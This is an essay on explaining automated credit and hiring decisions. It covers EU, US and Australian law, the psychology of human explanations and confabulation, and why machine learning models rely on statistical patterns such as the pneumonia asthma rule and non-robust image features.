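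A person can use the right in Article 86 if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must then give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This requirement comes closer than the GDPR to explaining why a hiring process as a whole rejected someone, which Brännström and colleagues found a vendor could not do. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so an applicant rejected by a fully automated process would normally still rely on the GDPR.

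It is unclear when Article 86 takes effect. Most of the Act applies from 2 August 2026, and Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, has no separate date. But shortly before that day, the EU's Omnibus on AI postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Those sections contain the main duties for high-risk systems, as well as Article 6, which makes the Annex III systems high-risk.

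An applicant could argue that she has had the right to an explanation since August 2026, because the legislators postponed Chapter III but not Article 86, and Annex III already lists the systems covered. A lender could reply that no system is legally high-risk until Article 6 applies in December 2027, so the right covers no systems before then. The lender's reading seems somewhat stronger, because Article 86 refers to *high-risk* systems listed in Annex III, and Article 6 exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk. Without Article 6, it is hard to tell which listed systems count as high-risk. But the text does not expressly make the right depend on Article 6, and a court or an official clarification will probably have to settle the point.

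### Principal reasons in the United States

American law has required lenders to give reasons since the 1970s, and the duty is the same whether a person or a program decides. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses a completed application generally has 30 days to send an adverse-action notice. The notice must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The lender must give every principal reason, and each must be a factor it actually scored. It can't just say that she fell short of its internal standards or qualifying score. According to the official commentary on the rule, more than four reasons are unlikely to help her.

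The "reasons" a lender must give are really the causes of its decision. The commentary says that the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender must disclose a factor such as the age of her car even if she cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. In the running example, the lender could write "two missed payments" without having to justify the −12.

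Regulation B does not prescribe one way to pick the principal reasons, and the choice can change the reasons in the letter even when the model and the decision stay the same. The commentary allows a lender to compare the refused applicant, factor by factor, with applicants who scored at or just above the cut-off. Suppose those applicants average 20 points for income, −12 for missed payments and 4 for years at their address. A refused applicant with 20, −24 and 6 scores below them only on missed payments. The commentary also allows a comparison with all applicants. If they average 45, −6 and 6, she is 25 points below them on income and 18 below on missed payments, so income becomes her largest shortfall.

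In a 2022 circular on black-box models, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which issues Regulation B, said that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if that means it cannot give specific and accurate reasons. In a second circular in 2023, it added that lenders may not just tick the nearest reason on the bureau's sample form if the real one is missing. The circulars interpreted existing law and added no duties. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. Whatever standing the two circulars now have, the Act and Regulation B still require specific principal reasons, and neither makes an exception for complex models.

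### Openness without reasons in Australia

From 10 December 2026, amendments to Australia's Privacy Act will require organisations covered by the Act to say in their privacy policies if they use computer programs, with people's personal information, for decisions that could significantly affect their rights or interests. The policy must name the kinds of personal information the programs use, the kinds of decisions they make on their own, and the kinds in which they do something "substantially and directly related" to making the decision.

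The duty is wider than the GDPR's in one respect, because it clearly covers decisions that a person makes with substantial help from software. It also covers favourable decisions, and people can read the policy before they apply. Someone choosing between two lenders could learn that one leaves loan decisions to a program and avoid it.

In the terms used earlier, this makes the use of automation more transparent but doesn't explain individual decisions. The organisation describes the kinds of information and decisions involved, but the new duty doesn't require it to tell a rejected applicant which of her data counted against her. If a lender in Sydney turns a woman down, she might learn from the policy that its software looks at repayment histories, but a customer the lender accepted would read the same sentence.

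## How do people explain their decisions, and how accurate are they?

Most people get their idea of a good explanation from the ones others give them every day, and many researchers think machines should meet the same standard. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* surveys more than 250 social science publications and describes what people expect of an explanation and how they put one together. However, experiments since the 1970s suggest that people's accounts of their own decisions are often untrue.

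### Why Elizabeth opened the door

Miller concludes that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people want to know why one thing happened rather than another, even if they leave the alternative, which he calls the foil, unsaid. For example, "Because she was hot" is a good answer to "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" for someone who expected her to leave it shut. It is a poor answer for someone who wonders why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, since the heat would explain that just as well. Someone who wonders why Elizabeth got up instead of Michael needs a different answer. Listeners are good at guessing the foil from the speaker's words and tone, but a program that receives only the word "Why?" may have little information to guess from.

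The philosopher Peter Lipton proposed that an explanation of why one thing happened rather than another should name a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the history of the alternative. If the dog was scratching at the door, that explains why Elizabeth opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, because nothing similar drew her to the air conditioning. This rule makes explaining easier, since the explainer can leave out everything the two cases share.

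Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, sort contrasts by what the questioner compares, and the refused loan applicant could ask a question of each kind. If she asks why the lender refused her rather than accepting her, any change that raises her score from 42 to 50 is an answer. If she asks why her neighbour got a loan and she didn't, the answer depends on how he differs from her. Suppose he has also missed two payments and lived at his address for three years, but earns $60,000. He scores 52, and his income explains the difference. She might also ask why the same lender accepted her a year ago but refused her now. If her income was the same then and she had no missed payments on file, she scored 64, and the missed payments explain the change. Van Bouwel and Weber don't think every why-question has a hidden foil, though. Someone who asks out of curiosity may want the whole chain of causes.

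Even after the foil is clear, many causes remain. Elizabeth could open the door because somebody had left it unlocked, because its hinges worked and because she has arms. People name one or two causes and ignore the rest. In a classic experiment, Kahneman and Tversky gave people a story of a few paragraphs about a Mr. Jones, who dies when a teenager on drugs drives a truck into his car. According to Miller, a diagram of this story contains more than 20 events and 30 causes. The participants completed a sentence beginning "If only". When Mr. Jones had taken an unusual route home, they tended to wish he had taken the normal one. When he had taken his normal route but left work early, they more often wished he had left on time. When the experimenters asked them to imagine the feelings of the teenager's family, they more often changed something the teenager did.

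When people explain an event, they tend to select causes that were unusual. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 partly because there was oxygen in the atmosphere, but people cite a faulty seal instead, because there is oxygen at every launch. Their choice also depends on whose perspective they take. Miller reports that they prefer to cite deliberate acts over accidents and recent events over distant ones.

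People also adapt their explanations to the listener. A guest sweating in a hot room doesn't need to be told that it is hot, but he may not know that the air conditioning has broken down. Slugoski and colleagues tested this with a police report about George, who had been charged with assault after a school fight. Participants read about both George and the circumstances of the fight, then explained the assault to someone who supposedly knew about only one of these, or neither. They chose causes they thought the listener hadn't heard about.

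Saying too much can also mislead people. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict a student's grades from the number of hours he studied each week, which was either 3 or 31. Adding irrelevant facts about him made the predictions less extreme in both cases. The effect disappeared when the researchers said they had picked the facts at random, which suggests that people normally assume that what they are told is relevant. A refusal letter that lists eight trivial factors beside two missed payments might therefore make the missed payments seem less important than they were.

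Miller's other main finding is that probabilities rarely make good explanations by themselves. "Most people open a door on a hot day" may be true, but it doesn't explain why Elizabeth did. Miller gives the example of a student who asks her teacher why she got only 50% on an exam. Hearing that most students got about 50% won't satisfy her. Hearing why they did would help, and hearing what went wrong in her own paper would help more.

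These preferences can lead people away from the truth. Lombrozo described to participants a patient whose symptoms could come from one disease or from several. Many preferred the single disease even when given figures showing that the combination was more likely, and they chose the combination only when it was much more likely. Miller accepts that a true cause isn't always the best explanation for a person. He suggests that if the aim is to win someone's trust, it may sometimes be better to give a less likely explanation that convinces them. But he acknowledges that the explainer and the listener then have different goals, since the listener asked in order to understand the decision. A machine's explanation could meet human standards of selection, contrast and tact and still mislead the listener.

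### What people say about deliberate acts

*Attributions as Behavior Explanations* (Malle, 2003) offers a theory of how people explain behaviour that starts from the difference between what people do on purpose and what merely happens to them. If Elizabeth trips over the doorstep, people look for a cause, such as a loose tile, but if she opens the door on purpose, they look for her reasons, which are the beliefs, desires and values in light of which she acted. For example, she wanted to cool down, believed the air outside was cooler, and perhaps likes fresh air. The theory is an alternative to the view textbooks long taught, that people explain behaviour roughly as a statistician would, by noticing which factors vary along with it.

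Knobe and Malle, in *Self and Other in the Explanation of Behavior*, show how reasons differ from other facts about a person's mind. If Jessie punishes her son, someone could explain it by saying that she thought he broke the window, or that she is a tyrant. Jessie may well have thought "My son broke the window; therefore I should punish him", but she surely didn't think "I am a tyrant; therefore I should punish my son". Her tyranny may be part of the explanation, but as background to her reason, which Malle calls its causal history. Emotions, unconscious motives, upbringing and culture are usually part of that background too.

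A human loan officer's refusal could have both kinds of explanation. Her reason might be that she believed the applicant would default and wanted to protect the bank. The causal history might be that a borrower had cheated her the week before and she was still angry. Both could be true, but she would probably mention only the first. Knobe and Malle argue that people give more reasons for their own actions than onlookers do, partly because reasons make them look free and in control. Someone who tidies her desk would rather say she thought it would help her study than that she is compulsively neat. People also have better access to their own reasons than onlookers do, or at least they "believe they know" them, as Knobe and Malle put it.

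People also expect explanations of a machine's behavior to give its purpose. In *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* (2025), 54 people explained what a car did in 14 driving scenarios, and 382 others rated explanations. The raters thought explanations in terms of purpose were significantly better than counterfactual ones, and it made no difference whether a person or a computer was driving. The more purpose they saw in an explanation, the more they tended to trust it.

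This result fits poorly with EU law, since the EU's Court of Justice allows a lender to explain a score with a counterfactual. But ratings measure what people like, which may differ from what they can use. An applicant who hopes to reapply would learn more from "With only one missed payment, you would have got the loan" than from "We wanted to avoid a default".

### Judgments that come before their reasons

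Malle's theory describes how people talk about decisions. It doesn't show that they decide by laying out their beliefs and desires and drawing a conclusion. For example, an experienced loan officer may feel uneasy about an application before she can say what bothers her.

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein considered when such intuitions deserve trust in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Klein had studied fire commanders who correctly sized up burning buildings in seconds, while Kahneman had studied confident experts who were wrong. They agreed that the cues an expert notices must be reliably connected with what happens next, and that she must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn those connections. Firefighters and nurses often meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or forecast politics years ahead generally don't. Kahneman and Klein also warn that confidence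 is a poor guide to accuracy.

Lending seems to fall in between. Payment records help predict defaults, but a loan officer may wait years to learn how a loan turned out. She never learns whether the people she refused would have repaid, so a mistaken prejudice against them could last her whole career.

An intuition that meets both conditions can be reliable even if the expert can't explain it. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022), a philosophical comparison of human and machine opacity, describes one way this happens. A doctor learns the reasons for a rule during her training and applies it consciously at first. After years of practice, she applies it without effort and may have forgotten the reasons. The physicians who believed and followed rules they could not justify to Clancey may have been in this position. Peters thinks such a judgment can deserve more trust than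 an equally unexplained output from a neural network, because it began with reasons that other professionals had tested. He concedes that people absorb stereotypes and unjust customs in the same way. Under Kahneman and Klein's conditions, the doctor's track record would be better evidence that her intuition is reliable than how she acquired it.

Moral judgments are harder to check, because often no later outcome shows who was right. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt describes how people react to a story about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who sleep together once. They use contraception, tell nobody, and feel closer afterwards. Most people say at once that this was wrong. When asked why, they mention the danger of inbreeding or emotional damage, and the interviewer points out that the story rules these out. Many then give up their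 reasons but keep their verdict, saying they can't explain it and just know it is wrong. Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding. He concludes that a quick feeling usually produces the judgment, and that reasoning comes later and serves mainly to persuade other people, much as a lawyer argues for a client.

The story may not show quite so much. Royzman and colleagues reported in 2015 that many people don't believe the affair would be harmless. If so, they had a reason, and the interviewer had only told them not to use it. People can also change their intuitions by thinking. Pizarro and Bloom, replying to Haidt, point out that people can deliberately change how they look at a situation. Peters, who cites them, adds that people can train themselves out of stereotyped reactions by repeatedly meeting counterexamples. And someone who runs out of arguments may have reached a value she holds for its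 own sake, so her silence doesn't prove that feeling alone decided the matter. Still, the experiment gives good grounds to doubt that people's first reasons produced their verdict, because they kept the verdict after dropping those reasons.

Values also affect what people call a cause. Miller describes an experiment by Joshua Knobe in which the chairman of a company approves a programme to make a profit and says he doesn't care about its effect on the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% of participants said he had harmed it intentionally. When it helped, only 23% said he had helped it intentionally. In another study, by Samland and Waldmann, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen and leave none in the cupboard. If the rules allow only assistants to take pens, people rate the professor as more than three times as strong a cause of the shortage.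 Both took one pen, so the participants seem to have been judging who was to blame.

### Reasons for choices nobody made

A confabulation is a sincere but false account of one's own reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), a review that included several of their own experiments, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that confabulation is common. In the best-known experiment, shoppers chose which of several pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, they thought was best. The pairs were identical, but people favoured those on the right. No one mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have affected their choice, almost everyone said no.

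Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their choices. When someone asks them why they chose something, they look for a plausible cause, drawing on common beliefs about what makes people do things. In support, Nisbett and Wilson found that outsiders who had only heard an experiment described guessed much the same causes as the participants gave. People can therefore be right about themselves when the real cause is also the one common sense suggests. A loan officer who refuses an applicant because of his missed payments will probably give that reason correctly, but she may also give it, and believe it, when she was reacting to his accent.

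The stockings experiment is limited as evidence about reasons, because the shoppers missed an influence that they would never have counted as a reason. Nobody thinks a stocking is better for being on the right. Defenders of self-knowledge can say that people are bad at detecting such influences but still know what they took into account. A later series of experiments challenged this defence by changing the choice itself.

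Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published the first of these studies in *Science* in 2005. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, the participant then received the chosen photograph and explained the choice. In three of those cases, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed about 13% of these swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even when the researchers counted every sign of suspicion afterwards.

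In the other cases, participants explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had, such as earrings, so these could not have been their reasons for the original choice. The researchers, who named the effect choice blindness, found these explanations about as detailed, emotional and certain as the ones people gave for their real choices. For anyone who relies on explanations, this similarity may be more worrying than the low rate of detection, because a listener could not have told the two kinds apart by how they sounded.

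The experiments show that people can fail to notice a mismatch between a choice and its explanation. But Peters points out that the participants gave no reasons for their original choices before the swap, so the experiments don't show that they were wrong about why they first preferred a face. The task was also trivial, with no file to consult and nothing at stake. Choosing the more attractive of two strangers is very different from reading a credit record. It is closer to judging whether a job candidate would "fit in", so the experiments give more reason to doubt people's explanations of that kind of judgment.

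### The double-standard argument

If people explain themselves this badly, it may seem unfair to expect more of machines. Esposito objected to this double standard, and several philosophers have used the psychological evidence to argue against it. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), whom Peters quotes, write that people are "frequently mistaken about their real (internal) motivations and processing logic". They reject the idea that human decisions are more transparent because somebody can inspect them more deeply. Cameron Buckner uses the choice-blindness experiments to reach a similar conclusion about deep neural networks. A program that explains a network has to infer what drove the output, and Buckner thinks people have to infer what drove their own choices too.

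The argument is that nobody can give a complete and accurate causal account of a human decision, yet people trust human decisions based on reasons given afterwards, so a machine should also be acceptable if it gives reasons of that kind. In a later paper, Zerilli turned this into a test. A machine's explanation is good enough if it lets people predict what the system will do with other inputs at least as accurately as human decision-makers' explanations let people predict their decisions. Peters knew of no study that had made this comparison.

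The argument succeeds against anyone who demands a complete causal account before a machine may decide anything, since a bank has never had to give one for a loan officer's decision. But it shows only that people often put up with false explanations, which doesn't make those explanations acceptable. The same experiments could equally be a reason to demand more of people. If recruiters often don't know why they rejected someone, an employer might ask them to write down their criteria before they see any applications.

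People also probably don't trust human decisions because of the stated reasons alone. Judges must publish their reasons, and other judges can overturn their decisions. Jocelyn Maclure, whom Peters cites, argues that such institutions compensate for the weaknesses of individual minds. A machine whose explanations nobody checks should therefore not be compared with a judge.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2022) defend the double standard. They identify two kinds of situation in which algorithms should have to be more transparent than people, and they apply their case to automated transport. Driving shows why someone might hold that view. If a driver runs a red light and gives a false explanation, the error concerns one driver, but if a self-driving car runs one, every car with the same software may have the same fault, and engineers can't fix it using an explanation that is plausible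 but false.

Machines are also easier to test than people. Nisbett and Wilson had to compare groups of people because they could not send the same shopper back to choose, as if for the first time, with the stockings in a different order. A lender can rerun its model on altered copies of the same application. It seems reasonable to ask for more accuracy where it takes little effort to get. But these considerations mostly support a higher standard for what engineers and regulators can examine, and don't imply that an applicant needs a longer letter from a machine than from a person.

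### When a reason binds the person who gives it

Peters instead objects that the double-standard argument treats a stated reason only as a report about the past. He draws on philosophers who think that such statements also shape the speaker's later conduct, a process they call mindshaping. Suppose a recruiter says that she rejected a candidate because he lacked relevant experience. If she then hires someone with equally little experience, her colleagues will accuse her of inconsistency rather than conclude that experience matters to her only sometimes. She knows this, so she is under pressure to act on the reason she gave. Even if it was false when she gave it, it may become true of her later decisions. Schauer similarly observed that giving a reason commits the speaker to a broader rule, and Peters adds the psychological claim that people usually keep to the commitment.

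A separate program that explains a network has no such effect on it. In Peters's example, a network predicts which convicts will reoffend and relies on their ethnicity, which in the existing records goes together with their age. The explanation program reports that age was the deciding factor. That explanation is unfaithful, although age will often predict what the network does, and it stays so until an engineer finds the error, because reporting age doesn't make the network use it. (A language model that states reasons for its own answers can also give a false account.)

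Peters cites later choice-blindness experiments as evidence that people adjust to their stated reasons. In one (Johansson, Hall and Sikström, 2008), participants chose between the same pairs of faces a second time. Those who had been tricked into explaining why they chose a face they had actually rejected tended to pick that face the second time. Strandberg and colleagues (2018) asked people to rate political statements and then told some of them, falsely, that they had taken the opposite view. Many didn't notice and defended the view they had never expressed. Their attitudes shifted toward that view, and the shift was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for the view.

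These results support part of Peters's argument. They show that after people explain a choice, their later choices come into line with it, but not that the stated reason now guides those choices. Someone who praised the earrings and picked the same face again might show no preference for earrings in other photographs. The recruiter's case depends on the stated reason guiding later decisions, since her colleagues want to know whether lack of experience will count against the next candidate.

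In both experiments, people stuck to an account that was false to begin with. That makes them easier to predict, but it doesn't help the candidate the recruiter has already rejected. Peters accepts that people can't change the past cause of a decision, and claims only that their explanations become more accurate over time.

Peters also argues indirectly that stated reasons are reliable on the whole. If people were usually wrong about their reasons, they would keep breaking the commitments that go with them, and others would keep complaining, but such complaints are fairly rare. This is weaker than the experimental evidence, since complaints may be rare because few people can see enough decisions to notice a pattern. A recruiter who rejects women for lack of experience but hires equally inexperienced men could go unchallenged for years, as each candidate sees only her own letter. Peters himself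 expects pressure from others to work best where colleagues check one another's decisions, as in medicine and the courts.

His conclusion is modest enough to hold despite these doubts. He claims that human decisions are *sometimes* more transparent than those of machines, and accepts that machines may be more accurate or trustworthy overall. As he reads them, Zerilli and colleagues moved from saying that people are frequently mistaken to denying that human decisions are ever more transparent. One well-supervised hospital department, where doctors hold one another to the reasons they give, would refute that.

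Peters warns that this difference may mislead people. They trust a stated reason partly because they assume that whoever gives it will act in line with it. An applicant who reads a program's letter may therefore expect the next decision to follow the same rule, although nothing in a complex model ensures it. Peters suggests telling people that a program's reasons carry no such commitment, but worries that they might then stop trusting highly accurate systems.

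The lender could also make the commitment itself. It could promise the loan to applicants who correct the fault named in its letter, provided nothing else has changed, and overrule or repair the model if it would still reject them. Applicants could then hold the lender's managers to the reason they gave. Peters compares a single person with a single system, not combinations of the two, so his argument doesn't count against this arrangement. The lender would need to be fairly sure its letters were accurate before making the promise, because each false explanation could oblige it to make a loan that its model would reject.

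## Why does a machine decide by statistical patterns and not by human reasons?

A loan officer may refuse an applicant because she believes he will default. The credit formula's −12 for a missed payment comes from a training procedure that never checks whether a pattern is a good reason to refuse anyone.

### What training keeps

Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past borrowers, of whom 110 defaulted. With no other information about them, a model can do no better than predict a default risk of 0.11 for each. The training procedure measures the model's error by squaring the gap between each prediction and the outcome (1 for a default, 0 for repayment) and adding up the squares, which gives a total of 97.9.

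Now suppose that 100 of these borrowers typed their names entirely in capital letters. Twenty of them defaulted, compared with 90 of the other 900. If the model predicts 0.20 for people who use capitals and 0.10 for everyone else, its total error falls to 97.0. The improvement is small, but the procedure adjusts the model to reduce error, so it will usually give capital letters some weight. Missed payments get their weight in the same way, and they get more only because they reduce the error more.

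A person would want to know what capital letters have to do with repaying a loan. Perhaps some of these borrowers were in a hurry, had poor eyesight, or used an old phone. The calculation doesn't depend on why the pattern exists. Developers test a trained model on records it has not seen, which exposes patterns that were only coincidences in the original thousand. But a pattern that keeps predicting will pass this test even if nobody would accept it as a reason.

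*Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI* (Kasirzadeh, 2019) describes in general terms how an algorithm learns from pairs of inputs and outputs. The algorithm treats the outputs as the correct values of an unknown function g(x), then searches for a function f(x) that comes as close to them as possible by minimising the total error. Many functions may come about equally close, and the search does not favour the one that a loan officer would recognise.

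### Too complex to follow, or too strange to accept

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) gives a much-cited account of why people find the results hard to understand. Burrell identifies a mismatch between machine learning and human reasoning, which she separates from two other causes of opacity, secrecy and lack of technical training. Machine learning optimises across a great many features at once, whereas people reason about a few things at a time and want each of them to mean something. One of her examples is a neural network that reads handwritten digits. A person might say she recognises an 8 by its two loops, but the network doesn't divide the task into loops and strokes. Its units respond to whatever combinations of pixels helped to reduce the error, and most of these combinations have no name.

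In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) build on Burrell's account and argue that it covers two distinct problems that people tend to confuse. A model is inscrutable if its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that nobody can follow them in practice. It is nonintuitive if people can follow the rules but can't make sense of why they hold.

Four mathematical properties affect how inscrutable a model is, and the three-feature credit formula is simple in all four respects. It is linear, so a third missed payment lowers the score by the same 12 points as the first. It is monotonic, so another missed payment never raises the score. It is continuous in income, so a small raise never makes the score jump. And it has only three inputs. Someone who knows these facts can predict how the formula will score a new applicant. Nobody could do this for a model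 with several hundred features, some of which raise the score up to a point and then lower it.

The model that penalises capital letters is even simpler, but it would baffle an applicant who read it. The legal scholar Paul Ohm, whom Selbst and Barocas quote, imagines marketers using the fruit people eat at breakfast to decide which shoes to advertise to them. Anyone can read such a rule, but intuition neither supports nor contradicts it, so Selbst and Barocas prefer the word "nonintuitive" to "counterintuitive".

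When a model is inscrutable, people need a usable description of its rules, but when it is nonintuitive, they need to know why the rules are what they are. Selbst and Barocas find that both the law and the technical research concentrate almost entirely on describing the rules.

Selbst and Barocas doubt that limiting models to causes and excluding mere correlations, a common suggestion, would make the models more intuitive. A person's behavior on a given day may depend on mood, sleep and food, and careful experiments can find causes as unexpected as any correlation. They think critics of "mere correlation" are often objecting to correlations that don't fit a familiar causal story, and that story may be false.

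### The asthma rule

The best-known example of a pattern that predicted well but would have been a terrible reason for a decision comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of data, when comparing a patient who died with one who survived, a network assigned the higher risk to the one who died 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a standard weighted-sum method.

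The project also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules, and one rule was that pneumonia patients with asthma are *less* likely to die than others. Caruana, Lou and colleagues described the case in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied them the treatment that lowered their death rate.

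The doctors behind those records knew that asthma makes pneumonia dangerous, and they treated patients accordingly. Their treatment worked so well that the records linked asthma to a lower risk of death. The training procedure had only that statistical link, not the doctors' reason. In one sense it made no mistake, because its task was to predict deaths among patients who received the usual care, and it did. But the project needed to know how many would die without that care.

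The researchers kept the networks out of the planned clinical trial and used logistic regression instead. The regression model had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by changing one weight. They could also have repaired the networks, for instance by retraining them without the asthma patients, but they worried that a network might contain similar patterns that nobody had found. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

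Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer type of readable model on 14,199 patients from the project, with 46 features each. The model fits a separate curve for each feature's effect, adds a few terms for pairs of features, and sums the results. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk. The researchers could delete that term or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk, but either repair is partly guesswork because the records contain little evidence about asthma patients who went without intensive care. Chest pain and chronic lung disease also seemed to lower the risk, and the researchers suspected the same cause.

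Other parts of the model were puzzling. The risk rose abruptly at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might have changed people's insurance and activity around 67, and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently, but they also say that the jump at 86 may be an artefact. These explanations are plausible, but that is poor evidence that any of them is true. This fits Selbst and Barocas's view that people can use intuition to judge rules that are obviously good or bad, but not rules that are merely strange, which they think are often the most valuable things machine learning finds.

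Whether a pattern needs repair also depends on how the model will be used. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) says that the original pneumonia model is correct for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care, and under that care asthma is associated with a lower risk of death.

### Image features that people cannot see

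A doctor could explain the asthma rule once somebody had read it, but some of the patterns that predict well in images may be invisible to people. The evidence comes from research on adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong label.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these alterations work because classifiers rely on real but fragile patterns. In their simplest case there are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and a feature f assigns a number to each image x. The feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive, so that high values tend to go with one class and low values with the other. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an adversary makes the most damaging small change to every image. A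 non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it does not favour a tail or an ear over any other pattern that predicts equally well.

To test the idea, they built a training set of altered images with wrong labels. For example, they might alter a photograph of a dog imperceptibly until an ordinary classifier called it a cat, then label it "cat". They did this to the whole set, choosing the wrong labels at random, so the visible content of the images was almost no help in predicting the labels. They then trained a new classifier on this set alone and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten kinds of object, it was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a classifier with normal training.

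In a harsher version, every class received one fixed wrong label, so all the dogs might be labelled as cats. A classifier that learned from visible content would then tend to get ordinary photographs wrong, but this one still got 43.7% of them right. The alterations must therefore have carried information that also occurs in ordinary photographs, where people don't see it.

Later work supports parts of this account and qualifies others. The philosophy paper *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed the labels that machines had given to adversarial images. They did well above chance for most of the images, so the machines' labels were evidently not wholly alien to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features respond to small patterns that look like noise but are entangled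 with meaningful ones, so these features may be easier to interpret than they seem.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raise a stronger objection in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They tested whether non-robust features remain useful when a network learns without labels, for example by restoring noisy images. For each training method, they divided the accuracy a network reached from non-robust features by the accuracy it reached from natural images. On one collection of photographs, the ratio was 0.645 for ordinary training with labels, but 0.141 for a method that restores noisy images and 0.074 for one that learns to match altered copies of the same picture. Robust features kept at least two thirds of their value under every method. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of training and reveal little about what is in the image.

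Newer studies look for the cause inside the network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. In its experiments, adversarial images activated many interfering features at once, and ordinary models had about twice as much interference as models trained to resist attack. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this with the older account. Training against attacks makes a network drop non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less. The dropped features had also interfered more, on average, than those the networks kept.

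Researchers therefore still disagree about what non-robust features are and how much of the vulnerability they explain. But classifiers did learn to recognise ordinary photographs from the absurd training set, and any account has to be consistent with that. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a model relies on such features, an explanation of it can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. An explanation that points to the dog's ears makes sense, but it leaves out part of what determined the label. They think developers would have to change the training itself to get explanations that are both. The problem is probably smaller in lending, where, as Selbst and Barocas note, experts usually define the features by hand, and "length of employment" at least means something.

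### Do machines lack intuition, emotion and values?

People sometimes sum up the difference between human and machine decisions by saying that machines have no intuition, emotions or values. The claim is weakest for intuition. A model needs reliable cues and good feedback from its training data, much as Kahneman and Klein's experts need them from experience. Like the experienced doctor, it responds to a combination of cues without working through an argument. If its records cover only people who got loans, it can also share the loan officer's blind spot about those she refused.

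One difference is that the expert knows things about the world that are not in the data. A doctor who noticed that few of her asthma patients died of pneumonia would probably remember that she had sent them to intensive care. The pneumonia models had 46 features for each patient, but none of them recorded intensive care.

The credit formula has no emotions, so it can't refuse someone out of anger at a borrower who cheated the lender last week. But emotions can affect a model through its labels, the past answers it learns to reproduce. If the lender trains a model on which applicants its officers approved, the model will learn any effect their anger or prejudice had on those approvals. Training on who repaid avoids some of this.

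Choosing the label is also one way people put values into a model. Kasirzadeh gives the example of Nora, a competent candidate rejected by a hiring algorithm. Staff turnover is expensive, so her prospective employer might define a good employee as one likely to stay, and train the algorithm to predict that. Another company might choose sales or colleagues' ratings and get a different model from the same applications. Nora could learn which features counted against her without learning that the company treats staying as the measure of merit, which is what she would most want to dispute.

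Kasirzadeh concludes that a full explanation should cover the features that caused the result or merely correlated with it, as well as the statistical assumptions, the goal of the optimisation, the particular training data, and the choice of which facts about Nora to turn into numbers. Tim Miller's survey of explanation covered only causes, and she thinks explainable AI loses something important by following it. Most applicants wouldn't want all of this in a letter, but an auditor or a works council might.

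Values also enter where the lender draws the line between yes and no. Suppose the lender has a model that estimates each applicant's risk of default, and that it loses $8,000 on a default and gains $2,000 on a loan that the borrower repays. If the risk is p, the expected profit on a loan is

2,000 × (1 − p) − 8,000 × p

which is zero when p is 0.20. A lender that cares only about profit refuses everyone above that line.

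The managers may decide that refusing someone who would have repaid is also bad, because she might lose the chance to buy a car and the lender loses a customer. If they count each such refusal as a cost of $1,000, refusing an applicant has an expected cost of 1,000 × (1 − p), and they should lend as long as the expected loss on the loan is smaller than that. The line moves to 3,000 ÷ 11,000, or about 0.27.

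A loan to an applicant with a risk of 0.25 has an expected loss of $500, so the lender refuses her under the first policy. Under the second policy, refusing her has an expected cost of $750, so she gets the loan. The model, her data and her estimated risk are the same in both cases, so an explanation of how the model calculated 0.25 would be the same too. It would not show that the outcome depended on a choice by the managers. The stricter policy is no more neutral than the other, since it counts the harm of a wrongful refusal as zero.

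### Publishing the design choices

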